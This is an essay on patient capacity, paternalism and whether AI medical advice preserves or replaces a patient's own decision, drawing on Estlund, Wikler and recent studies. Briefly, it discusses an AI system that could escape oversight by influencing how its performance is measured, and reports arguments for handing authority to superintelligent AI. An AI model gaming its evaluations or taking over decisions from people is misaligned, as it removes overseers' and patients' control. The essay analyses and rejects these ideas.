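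A patient can make a better choice than a surgeon who knows more medicine. Suppose a choice serves the patient's aims only if the person making it gets both the medical facts and her priorities right, and that the two kinds of mistake are independent. In this invented example, after a good explanation, she gets the facts right 90% of the time and her own priorities right 95% of the time. The surgeon gets the facts right 98% of the time and her priorities right 70% of the time. She then chooses well about 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.95), and he does so about 69% of the time (0.98 × 0.7).

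The result depends heavily on that 70%. A doctor who had treated her for twenty years might get her priorities right 95% of the time, which would raise his score to 93% and put him ahead of her. A husband with medical training could also score higher than her. If she had authority only because she was more likely to be right, she would lose it whenever someone else was more likely to be right than she was.

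John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, wanted a firmer rule than that. He held that nobody may force a person to do something merely because it would be better for him. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin finds two kinds of argument for this rule in Mill, one from the good consequences of leaving people alone and one from the value of free choice itself. Dworkin thinks the first supports only a presumption against interfering, and that even the second allows some paternalism.

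Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, find the same weakness in appeals to the patient's well-being. Directing her own life is good for her, which is a reason not to overrule her, but it is only one part of her well-being. A doctor who wants what is best for her can take this into account and still conclude that she would be better off with the operation. They also reject the claim that doctors always know too little to judge. In their view, there are too many cases in which someone is clearly making a bad choice for herself, even allowing for the value of making it.

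### Her own body

The passenger who wants to land the plane is asking to do something that affects everyone on board, whereas Mrs Candura was asking her surgeons to leave her alone. She did not need to understand surgery to refuse it, just as a householder can turn away a plumber without understanding plumbing.

The right to one's own body explains why surgeons need permission to operate, but not why that permission has to come from the patient. Bromwich and Millum point out that a toddler has a right against bodily harm but cannot waive it, so her parents consent to treatment on her behalf.

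Bromwich and Millum separate two rights that a patient with capacity normally has. The first is the power to permit things that would otherwise wrong her, such as a blood test. For this she only needs to be able to value something, meaning to think it worthwhile and treat it as a reason to act. The second is a claim against anyone overriding her decision for her own good. For this she must be able to be responsible for what she does.

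Bromwich and Millum give the example of Medhi, a man with moderate dementia and leukaemia who takes pride in helping others. He has given blood for years and knows what it involves, but he can't remember how donating plasma differs long enough to compare the two. Under the four-abilities standard, he could not consent to either donation. Bromwich and Millum would let him give blood, since he can value doing so and nobody has a good reason to stop him. But they would let others stop him from joining a risky early drug trial, because he is convinced that the experimental drug will cure him.

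Responsibility matters because a responsible person can accept a risk to herself. Bromwich and Millum think that if she knowingly refuses help, other people should normally disregard the harm to her when deciding whether to interfere. They allow exceptions when a minor interference would prevent something very grave.

This is the most promising account of the threshold's purpose. On this view, a person is responsible for a decision only if she can understand the relevant information, see how it applies to her, reason from her values and reach a conclusion. These are roughly the four abilities, and none requires medical training.

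The account depends on the claim that refusing help changes what others may do. Bromwich and Millum agree that a lifeguard should rescue a struggling swimmer who knew the risks, but they think the case changes if the swimmer knowingly and voluntarily refuses help. Anyone who thinks the lifeguard should still go in will not accept their explanation of why surgeons should hold back.

### Equal standing above the threshold

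Mrs Candura's surgeon was also able to take responsibility for decisions, and probably reasoned better than she did. It may seem odd that ability matters so much below the threshold for capacity but not at all above it.

The philosopher John Rawls compared this kind of equality to the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre. The law treats responsibility in much the same way. If a professor of finance and a cleaner who left school at fourteen take out the same foolish loan, both owe the full amount, even though the cleaner is worse at arithmetic. It would be unfair to give the professor more freedom to make such decisions while holding both equally responsible for the results.

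Without some such rule, authority would keep passing to whoever was most competent. Mrs Candura would lose authority over her treatment to her surgeon, and the surgeon, if she fell ill, would lose hers to the professor who trained her. Most people would then have no secure authority over their own bodies, because someone else is nearly always better at making decisions.

Equal standing explains why there should be a threshold above which extra ability doesn't count, but not where that threshold should be. A society could set it so high that only doctors qualified, and still treat all doctors as equals.

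### What a higher threshold would do

One reason for a low threshold is that most adults must be able to meet it. On the MacArthur study's test of understanding, every group of healthy volunteers averaged below 7 out of 10 after hearing the material once. If the pass mark were 7, the people who failed would need surrogates, but their spouses and children come from the same population and would often fail too, so doctors would end up making many more of the decisions.

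Giving doctors the final say would be dangerous even if they were better at deciding. Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe two standard objections to epistocracy, which is political rule by the more competent. Citizens can reasonably disagree about who is more competent, and the more competent may have biases, perhaps without realising it, that spoil their decisions.

The disagreement objection is weak in medicine, since hardly anyone denies that a surgeon knows more about gangrene than his patient. The bias objection is much stronger, since clinicians already question capacity more readily in some patients, such as those who refuse treatment. A high threshold would make it easier for a biased assessor to take authority away from an ordinary patient, because he could do it by accurately reporting her real defects, whereas a low threshold forces him to invent or exaggerate one.

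This is a good practical reason to keep the threshold low, but it can't be the whole explanation. An infallible, unbiased assessor would remove the danger of abuse, but it would still seem wrong for him to have Mrs Candura's leg amputated against her will.

### What makes the expert boss?

In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, the philosopher David Estlund named the mistake of moving directly from knowledge to authority. He responded to the suggestion that economists should get more votes because they know best by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund argued that getting from knowing better to being in charge requires another premise, though he didn't deny that some people know better.

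Estlund would accept expertise as a basis for political authority only if the claim to expertise were generally acceptable to reasonable citizens. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or college graduates know best, so he thinks nobody can justify giving those groups more power by appealing to their expertise.

Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's appeal to general acceptability was close to a circular defense of democracy. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's position fails to block every argument for rule by the knowledgeable.

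Caplan's reply has some force against majority rule, but much less against a patient. Mrs Candura wasn't claiming to outnumber her surgeons. Politics is also harder because a country can have only one tax law, so whoever sets it decides for people who disagree. Mrs Candura's refusal imposed no treatment on anybody else. (Authority over other people needs a separate defence.)

Estlund allows an exception to the patient's authority. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, he accepts that one person may plausibly take over from another whose competence is low enough, if the person taking over would do enough better. His example is children. In a draft paper, he calls this exception a "competence gap".

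The exception is less threatening if it requires both that the patient's competence is low and that the adviser's is much higher. A patient whose competence is not low would then keep her authority no matter how good her adviser became. If a large enough difference were sufficient, a competent enough adviser could take authority from any patient. Estlund's fuller statement includes both conditions, although the phrase "competence gap" suggests that only the difference matters.

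A parent's authority over a child can't come from the size of the gap in competence between them. A Nobel laureate is further ahead of his eight-year-old than a bus driver of average intelligence is of hers, but he has no more authority as a parent than she does.

### Wikler's enhanced majority

The philosopher Daniel Wikler has challenged the idea that we can judge whether a person's competence is too low without considering how able everyone else is. In 1979 he asked why people of normal intelligence may restrict the liberties of people with mild learning disabilities, when geniuses may not restrict theirs. The natural answer is that normal adults have enough ability to manage their lives, so being cleverer makes no difference, but how much ability is enough depends partly on what their society requires of them.

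He returned to the problem in a 2009 chapter on cognitive enhancement, the use of technology to raise mental ability. *Future Incompetence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes its main example. People with mild or even moderate learning disabilities may not think of themselves as slow when they live on certain farms, but they do as soon as they move to the city. Their minds haven't changed, but a more able majority has arranged city life to suit itself.

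The argument of the two works can be set out in steps:

1. A society may limit the choices of people who cannot manage the demands of life there, when this is necessary to protect them from serious harm.
2. How much ability a person needs in order to manage depends on how the society has arranged its work, money, laws and technology.
3. The able majority may arrange these things to suit itself, even if some people can then no longer manage.
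4. A person can therefore become incompetent, and justly lose some rights, without any change in her own mind.
5. A cognitively enhanced majority would be in the same position towards everyone else as the present majority is towards people with learning disabilities.
6. So it could justly limit the choices of everyone else for their own good.

Wikler accepts that the enhanced would be within their rights to restrict the unenhanced. He also wonders whether people should distrust anyone who appoints himself their guardian, or whether they object only because they would be the ones restricted. Anyone who accepts today's restrictions has to explain why the same reasoning would not apply to them.

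Gentzel's 2023 reply draws on classical liberalism. Gentzel accepts step 1, because liberals let competent people restrict the incompetent for their own protection. But Gentzel rejects step 5, because normal adults are competent and classical liberalism does not permit the enhanced to restrict competent people merely because the enhanced are more competent.

This is the right kind of reply, but Wikler's argument challenges drawing the line just below normal adults, so the reply needs a reason for drawing it there. Responsibility offers one. If a woman can answer for her choices today, she doesn't lose that ability when her neighbours become cleverer. Wikler could respond that in a sufficiently complicated society she might no longer understand what she was agreeing to, and so could not be responsible for it. She would then lose her authority decision by decision, as each became too complicated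 for her to understand.

Some liberals would in effect reject step 1. *The Duty Against Paternalism* treats freedom rather than autonomy as the liberal ideal, and holds that even the defective choices of children and mentally incompetent people deserve protection. This view would protect ordinary adults from an enhanced majority, but it also makes it hard to justify treating a delirious woman who pulls out her drip.

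Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, imagines a liberal state where genetic enhancement is safe and available to everyone, but many people refuse it because they distrust the authorities. Over generations, the enhanced families become cleverer, healthier and richer than the others. Bognar sees no reason why both groups couldn't keep the same civil and political rights, since many countries already have large health inequalities without corresponding inequalities in rights. He thinks that treating the refusers as incompetent would be impermissibly paternalistic. But he also discusses the fear that the abler group would come to dominate the other despite equal rights.

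Step 3 seems the weakest, and medicine itself is evidence against it. Treatments are far harder to understand than they were a century ago, and almost no patient could explain how an antibody drug works. Yet doctors have not declared most patients incapable of deciding. Doctors must explain the likely results in ordinary language, and patients need only a broad understanding of them. When experts have a duty to explain in this way, complexity is a much weaker reason to disqualify people.

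Wikler denies that people have a right against every arrangement that disadvantages the less talented. He is probably right, since such a right would forbid almost any technical progress. But people may still have a weaker right to reasonable help in coping with arrangements others have made. The Uniform Law Commission's model act already counts a patient as having capacity if she understands her decision with support. An enhanced majority with a duty to give such support would have to explain its medicine to the rest of us before declaring us unable to choose. It might succeed with most treatments, though perhaps not with one whose effects on a person's life could not be described in terms she could follow.

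### An AI system in place of the majority

Wikler and Gentzel wrote about enhanced human beings. Extending the argument to AI systems makes step 3 even weaker. Enhanced people would be citizens, and part of their case for a complicated society is that they would lose something in a simpler one. An AI system has no such claim unless it has interests of its own that count. The people who benefit from a society built around AI could make the claim instead, but then humans would be using the AI system to restrict other humans.

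Step 2 could become more worrying. If software agents negotiated every lease and insurance policy, a person without an agent might struggle as much as Wikler's farm worker does in the city. The same technology could explain the lease to her, so AI could raise or lower the level of ability that ordinary life requires.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Estlund's point to AI, but in government rather than medicine. He argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. A moderate difference is manageable. Legislators know less than central bankers, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governors and eventually replace them. If the bank explains its reasoning badly, the other checks still work.

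Rost calls the difference radical when the overseers can no longer judge the system's performance for themselves. The checks then fail together, because they all depend on that judgement. This holds even if the system is sincerely trying to do its job, which Rost assumes for the sake of argument.

One of Rost's examples, COMPAS, is a simple program on the manageable side of that line. It estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could use COMPAS to inform a sentence but not to determine it, and that they had to be warned about its limits. Rost observes that even if COMPAS predicted better than judges do, that would not give it the right to decide whether someone went to prison.

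Rost thinks the most promising route to legitimate authority for an AI system is the philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception". On this view, an authority is legitimate if following its directions helps people do what they already have reason to do. People don't have to understand the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to assess its track record. For example, a woman can sensibly take the tablets her cardiologist prescribes without knowing how they work if she has grounds to think that his patients do well.

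In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff adds that because an expert's authority is meant to make up for the unreliability of the person who obeys, obeying must not expose her to very similar problems. A patient who can't tell a good treatment from a bad one may also be unable to tell a good adviser from a bad one. But patients can often judge advisers better than treatments, because a hospital's survival figures are easier to check than a surgeon's reasoning.

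Rost doubts that people could keep assessing the track record of a vastly more capable system. Its actions might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. The system might also foresee how people would measure its performance, which could let it influence the measurements.

These worries are smaller for ordinary medical advice than for government. Researchers could randomly assign patients to the treatments a system recommends or to usual care, and count how many in each group were alive after five years. They could check the results this way without understanding the system, even if it were far better than any doctor. The worries return if the same system also keeps the records, chooses which outcomes to count, or shapes what patients say they want. Survival figures also can't show whether the system served someone who, like Mrs Candura, did not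 put survival first.

An adviser's excellent record gives a patient a strong reason to follow its advice, but it doesn't give the adviser permission to enforce that advice. Peter's *Political Authority and Expertise* reports a related objection from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who thinks Raz doesn't distinguish clearly enough between expertise and legitimate authority. A patient might be foolish to ignore a system with an excellent record, but deferring to it would still be her choice, and she could stop.

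### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. Their arguments were mostly about society as a whole, but they are also relevant to patients.

In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He urged his audience to reject the consensus, and published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). Teslo (2026) found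 more enthusiasm in San Francisco. In *Handing over humanity*, she wrote that many people there regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reports that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control. Supporters compare this with driverless cars, which they say should replace human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer.

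Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would really want AI to take over in "life-critical" cases. She also reported that he expects many cases in which humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei has often advocated human control, and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

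Rival executives defended human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it made decisions faster. He also said the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car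 or designing a cancer drug.

In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he then accuses his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products or facing the difficult questions behind the slogans.

Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. On 5 December, Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) argued that it was still reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

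Whether or not Amodei believes it, the argument for a handover that Mills reports needs the premise that Estlund found missing. If an AI system made better medical decisions than patients do, ignoring it might be irrational, but a patient with capacity is entitled to refuse good advice for poor reasons. Driverless cars are a misleading comparison because a bad driver can kill other people. Even Mill allowed society to restrict someone to protect others, but Mrs Candura's gangrene endangered only her.

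Amodei's stated principle that self-determination should not give way to efficiency would protect her. His distinction between governing and completing a task is also useful, but "life-critical" decisions in medicine usually involve both. A hospital could let an AI system diagnose gangrene, predict survival and even perform the surgery without reducing the patient's authority, but letting it choose whether to amputate would take that choice away from her.

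His rivals talk about human control, but they are no clearer on this point because they don't say which human should have it. If doctors used an AI system's recommendation to overrule patients who had capacity, humans would still be in control of the hospital, but the patients would have lost control of their treatment.

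## Does a patient who follows AI advice still decide?

If a patient agreed to whatever an AI system recommended, the system could take over her decision without anyone overruling her. Many people already take health questions to chatbots. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year.

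Suppose Nora, a 62-year-old who sings in a choir, has a small thyroid cancer that seems to be growing very slowly. She can have surgery now, or regular scans and an operation later if the cancer grows. Her hospital's AI system, which has her scans and records, recommends surgery. In this invented example, operating now would cut her risk of dying of the cancer from 1.5% to 1% but carry a 3% risk of permanent hoarseness. If she agrees to surgery, has she made the decision herself or only signed the consent form?

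### What the four abilities require of her

Nora needs to understand her illness, both options and their main risks, no matter who recommends the operation. Four other facts might matter to her: that the advice comes from an AI system, how often the system is wrong about patients like her, which outcomes its designers built it to favour, and that she may refuse.

Her surgeon should tell her all four, but capacity requires her to understand only the last. If he forgets to mention the AI system, he has failed to disclose something he should have, but she still makes the decision. If he explains three times that a computer program wrote the recommendation and she still thinks a professor did, she has capacity if she understands the operation, just as a patient who mistakes a junior doctor for a consultant does.

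A patient who thinks she has to follow the computer's advice is in a different position, because she doesn't see that she has a choice. Assessors who use the Aid to Capacity Evaluation already check whether patients know that they may refuse a human doctor's advice. If Nora thinks the recommendation is an order, her doctor should correct her. If she still can't grasp that she may refuse after several clear explanations, she lacks an understanding she would need with any adviser.

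Appreciation requires Nora to accept that she has cancer and that either option could affect her own life, but she doesn't have to believe the AI system. If she says "I'm not trusting a computer with my throat", she has rejected the system as an adviser without denying that she is ill. This distinction is harder to draw if the system's reading of her scan is the only evidence of cancer. In that case, her doubt may be sensible, and she needs a biopsy more than a capacity assessment.

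Trusting the system too much doesn't disqualify Nora either, since plenty of patients think their surgeon can't be wrong. A delusion might disqualify her. If she accepted surgery while believing that her dead husband was speaking through the system, an assessor would have to ask whether her choice depended on that belief, as the Ohio court did with the woman who thought an evangelist was her husband.

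The system's aims matter most for reasoning. If dying is a harm of 100, operating now prevents an expected harm of 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, because it lowers the risk of death by half a percentage point. The operation also carries a 3% risk of permanent hoarseness. If hoarseness is a harm of 5, the expected harm is 0.03 × 5 = 0.15, and surgery is better. If it is a harm of 25, as it might be for someone whose friends are all in her choir, the expected harm is 0.75, and monitoring is better. The better choice switches from surgery to monitoring when the harm of hoarseness reaches about 17. A system that put it at 5 could be right about all the medicine and still give Nora the wrong advice.

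She can't correct for this unless somebody tells her what the recommendation was meant to achieve. Some systems have no explicit list of weights. If hers is one of them, her doctor should tell her that he doesn't know how much weight it gave her voice. The doctor is at fault if he says nothing and she reasons soundly from what she has heard.

AI advice adds nothing to the last ability, expressing a choice, as long as Nora expresses it herself. If the hospital's software booked the operation because she hadn't objected within a week, she would not have expressed a choice.

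### What patients know about a surgeon's reasoning

Nora may know very little about how the system reached its recommendation, but she would probably know just as little about a surgeon's reasoning. Few patients ask how often their surgeon has recommended an unnecessary operation or what he earns from operating, though both can matter. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) cites evidence that even small gifts from industry can affect what doctors prescribe, and notes that paying doctors for each service may encourage more procedures.

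| What Nora might need to know | Should her doctor tell her? | Is it a condition of capacity? | What patients usually know about a human adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what is advising her | Yes | No | They have met the doctor |
| How often the advice is wrong for patients like her | Yes, or that nobody knows | No | Rarely anything |
| Which outcomes the adviser favours | Yes | No | Only what they can guess |
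| That she may refuse | Yes | Yes | The same requirement applies |

There is a good case for telling patients more about an AI system than they usually hear about a surgeon. According to *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, lay people have little independent basis for checking a system's recommendation. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between the answers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave to patients' questions, while ten lay people gave all three about the same ratings. The sample is tiny, but it would not be surprising if the result held more widely.

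Still, this is a reason for doctors to disclose more rather than to demand more ability from patients. *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues, 2026) reports 36 interviews with patients at a German transplant centre, many of them accompanied by a relative or other supporter. The patients wanted physicians to keep the final decision, and they understood little about how such systems work. If capacity required that understanding, patients could lose their medical authority simply because their hospital started using AI software.

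### Telling her how often it is wrong

A single error rate could mislead Nora, because a system may do well on average and badly for people like her. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes 960 responses in which OpenAI's consumer health tool advised how urgently the patient in a written case needed care. The most dangerous errors were at the extremes of urgency. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Written cases differ from real conversations, but a patient who knew only the average error rate would not have known that the tool was least reliable in emergencies.

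General warnings don't seem to help people much. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 500 people to see either the usual brief disclaimer or a set of cards about the risks of language models. Some cards were specific to health, and some explained why models make errors. The cards lowered people's trust by a little under half a standard deviation. Only people who already knew more about AI became more confident about when to rely on a model, and people who dislike analytical thinking became less confident.

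The experiment measured confidence, not good judgement. But the result suggests that Nora needs specific information she can use. Telling her "It recommends surgery for nearly everyone with a tumour this size, and two of our three surgeons would offer you monitoring" helps her more than telling her "AI can make mistakes".

### The case that AI help strengthens her authority

Nobody buys a house after one conversation with the estate agent, Allen and colleagues observe, yet patients often consent to surgery after one conversation with a doctor. They build on Wilkinson and Levy's idea of scaffolded autonomy. On this view, people govern their own lives with the help of friends, experts and tools, and this help is part of what makes their decisions autonomous. A language model could be one more support, and Allen and colleagues propose using it in four phases:

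1. Nora and her surgeon talk about what she wants from treatment, and he introduces the AI system.
2. She discusses the options and her values with the system at home, for as long as she likes.
3. The system writes a report on her questions, her concerns and what she seems to have understood, and points out any gaps.
4. The surgeon reads the report, talks to her about whatever is still unclear, and confirms her consent himself.

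The second phase could do a lot of good. Patients often don't ask questions they think are trivial, because they don't want to waste the doctor's time. Many also need to hear an explanation more than once, as the MacArthur volunteers did. Nora may know that her voice matters to her but not have worked out how much. An unhurried questioner could ask whether she would mind losing the top notes, or would mind only if she could no longer talk on the telephone. Allen and colleagues call this giving precision to her values. They also suspect that more patients would refuse treatment, because they would find it easier to say no to a screen than to a surgeon.

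Nora might be able to pass a capacity assessment only with the system's help. A sister's explanation can count as support under the Uniform Law Commission's model act, and it is hard to see why a program's explanation should not. English law requires a hospital to take all practicable steps to help her before finding her incapable. A hospital that owned a tool known to work and did not offer it might not have met that requirement.

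But the help has to make Nora herself understand. She shows that she does if she can describe the operation to her surgeon in her own words after the system explains it, but not if she just repeats answers it feeds her through an earpiece. Reading from notes falls somewhere in between, and the surgeon can find out more by asking something the notes don't cover, such as what she would do if a scan next spring showed that the cancer had grown.

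Clinicians should question patients themselves when assessing their capacity to decide. In *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025) suggest that language models could help teenagers develop and demonstrate this capacity, while clinicians remain responsible for assessing it. The same division makes sense for adults, because a system that both taught a patient and certified that she had learned would be assessing its own teaching.

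### The case that it replaces her judgement

Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, accepts that AI can support autonomy but argues that it can also damage the understanding, competence and voluntariness that autonomy depends on. Hofmann uses "algorithmic paternalism" to mean the use of software to limit or steer people's choices for their own supposed good.

Paternalism by an AI system can take several forms. If a patient, Nora, mainly wants to keep singing, the paternalism is weak when the system interferes only with how she pursues that aim, and strong when it treats the aim itself as a mistake and puts survival first. Listing surgery first is a nudge, and leaving out the option of monitoring is harder to excuse. One of Hofmann's examples is a hospital system that alerts staff when a patient tries to refuse a standard life-saving treatment. Such an alert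 would automate clinicians' habit of questioning refusals.

Paternalism normally involves somebody who thinks he knows best, but with AI there may be no such person. Hofmann thinks this makes paternalism harder to detect, since Nora can't ask anyone why the system favoured surgery or whose interests it served. That is a fair worry, though somebody chose the system, its instructions and the order of its questions, and a hospital can be made to name that person. Hofmann's article collects examples and arguments from the literature but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

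Nora may not even have a settled preference for the system to discover. She has probably never weighed her voice against half a percentage point in her chance of survival. If the system begins by asking how much she wants to see her grandchildren grow up, it may create the preference it then records. Allen and colleagues admit this danger but reply that a surgeon also has to ask questions in some order, and that auditors can examine a program's questions more easily than a surgeon's habits.

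The audit is difficult because patients who use the system may choose surgery more often than patients who don't either because it steers them or because they understand their options better. Allen and colleagues point out that good support should change some decisions. A more informative test would compare patients who all use the system and receive the same facts in different orders. If 60% chose surgery when the questions about survival came first, and 40% when the questions about the voice came first, the order alone would have determined the choice for at least a fifth of them.

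Critics also fear that people who rely on AI will lose skills. Hofmann cites evidence that endoscopists became worse at assessing cancer after working with AI. Allen and colleagues compare the worry with Socrates' complaint, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, that writing would ruin people's memories. Writing turned out to be worth it, and they think AI help with consent could be too.

The worry matters little for Nora, who will choose about her thyroid once and has no skill to lose. It matters more for a man who adjusts his own insulin every day and might forget how. It is also serious for Nora's surgeon, because he is the final check on the system in the four-phase procedure, and he can't be that check if he has forgotten how to explain an operation without the system's help.

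### What happens when lay people use AI for health decisions

A capable model doesn't guarantee a good decision. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a large language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

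Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a condition.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often omitted it from their answers. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and the share in users' final lists was hardly better, at 39%, so users were not picking out the good suggestions.

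All three models are now old, and today's would probably do better. A better model might also produce better questions, but Nora would still have to tell it that she sings.

The more recent *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the design of the conversation matters. Its participants were 802 American adults preparing to see a doctor. Some used a chatbot that Google had instructed to take them through a series of steps, from gathering their history to drafting questions. The others used the same model with minimal instructions. In surveys after 460 conversations, 74% of those who used the structured version felt prepared, compared with 57% of the others, and 81% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67%. Doctors who didn't know the study's design also rated the structured conversations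 as more comprehensive.

However, the patients' ratings were not significantly correlated with the doctors' ratings, so a patient who feels well prepared may not be. Both groups used AI, so the study can't show whether either chatbot was better than no chatbot. The study also didn't examine consent, since nobody tested what the patients understood about a treatment or tracked what they chose.

Few trials have tested AI-assisted consent so far. Allen, Earp and Wilkinson cite interactive consent tools for children's clinical trials that improved children's and parents' understanding. This is encouraging, but a tool that explains a trial does not usually recommend joining it, whereas Nora's system recommends surgery.

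The best evidence on how patients use AI over time is a study from China, *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), in which 25 patients kept diaries for four weeks. Of 587 entries about seeking advice, 478 involved only a language model. One woman with thyroid cancer used a model to compare three surgical options. Another, whose doctor wanted to schedule surgery that day, said she needed time to discuss it with the model and her family. She felt that "the initiative is in my own hands".

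Cao and colleagues see patients gaining power over their care. That may be true of the woman who asked for time, but it is less clear for a woman whose doctor recommended a course of light and ozone therapy. Based on the model's answer that one round was enough, she decided to stop after one, and later confirmed with her doctor that this was reasonable. She may have weighed the two opinions, or she may have deferred to the model instead of her doctor. Most participants were young women who already used AI, and the study had no comparison group.

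### How persuasive is the adviser?

A patient who defers to AI might do so because the advice is good or because the system is good at persuading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuasion in experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In the first experiment, people discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a human. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. In another experiment, AI raised the average gift to charity by 21 pence out of a possible pound, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

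The systems' advantage seems to come from how many claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to short messages at human speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Accuracy mattered much less. People's sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated with how much of what they heard was false.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found covert persuasion far weaker than open persuasion. The study gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero on that measure. A single openly persuasive conversation moved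 it by 21 points. One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up, and 40% of the people with the covert chatbot never encountered it.

Neither study tested medical choices. People might be harder to persuade about their own bodies than about economic policy, or they might be easier to persuade because they have fewer opinions about a subject like thyroid surgery. But Nora's situation looks more like the open conversation than the covert one, because the system is meant for discussing the subject and it comes up every time she uses it.

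Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect on opinions fell from about 13 points to 2 after five to ten months. But Nora might have her operation within weeks, before the effect had faded. If the system had persuaded her to choose monitoring instead, she could change her mind at the next scan. So a system that recommends the irreversible option needs more restraint. Hospitals could require short messages and equal space for both options, which would probably leave out little that patients wanted to know.

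### How to tell deciding from ratifying

Nora ratifies the recommendation if she would have agreed to whatever the system advised, regardless of what she cares about. To find out, her surgeon could ask what she would have done if the system had recommended monitoring, and what she would do if she didn't sing.

| Would different advice change her choice? | Would different values change it? | What this suggests |
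|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | She is using the advice as evidence |
| No | Yes | She has decided on her own grounds |
| Yes | No | She is ratifying |
| No | No | She holds a fixed idea, or has misunderstood the question |

People are not very good at predicting what they would have done, so the surgeon should also look for better evidence. He could ask which way she is leaning before she sees the recommendation and again afterwards. Suppose she leans towards monitoring because she is worried about her voice, then switches to surgery. If she explains that she had thought the risk of hoarseness was 30% and now knows it is 3%, she has learned something and used it. If she can say only that the computer recommended surgery, she is probably ratifying its recommendation.

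Allen and colleagues suggest other signs, including whether a patient's choice fits values she expressed earlier, whether it stays the same when she reconsiders it, and whether she can explain it in terms of her own priorities. They would also ask patients whether the decision felt like theirs. This is the weakest of their measures, because in research they cite, people rated their own understanding more highly when they believed that experts they could consult understood the subject. A patient with an AI system on her phone may feel that she understands her operation for the same reason.

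Nora may also choose to defer to the AI. She might say, "I told it about the choir, my surgeon has checked it, and I'd rather not lie awake comparing percentages." She is then deciding whom to trust, which people often do sensibly. This differs from ratifying because she can say why she trusts this adviser and what would make her stop trusting it.

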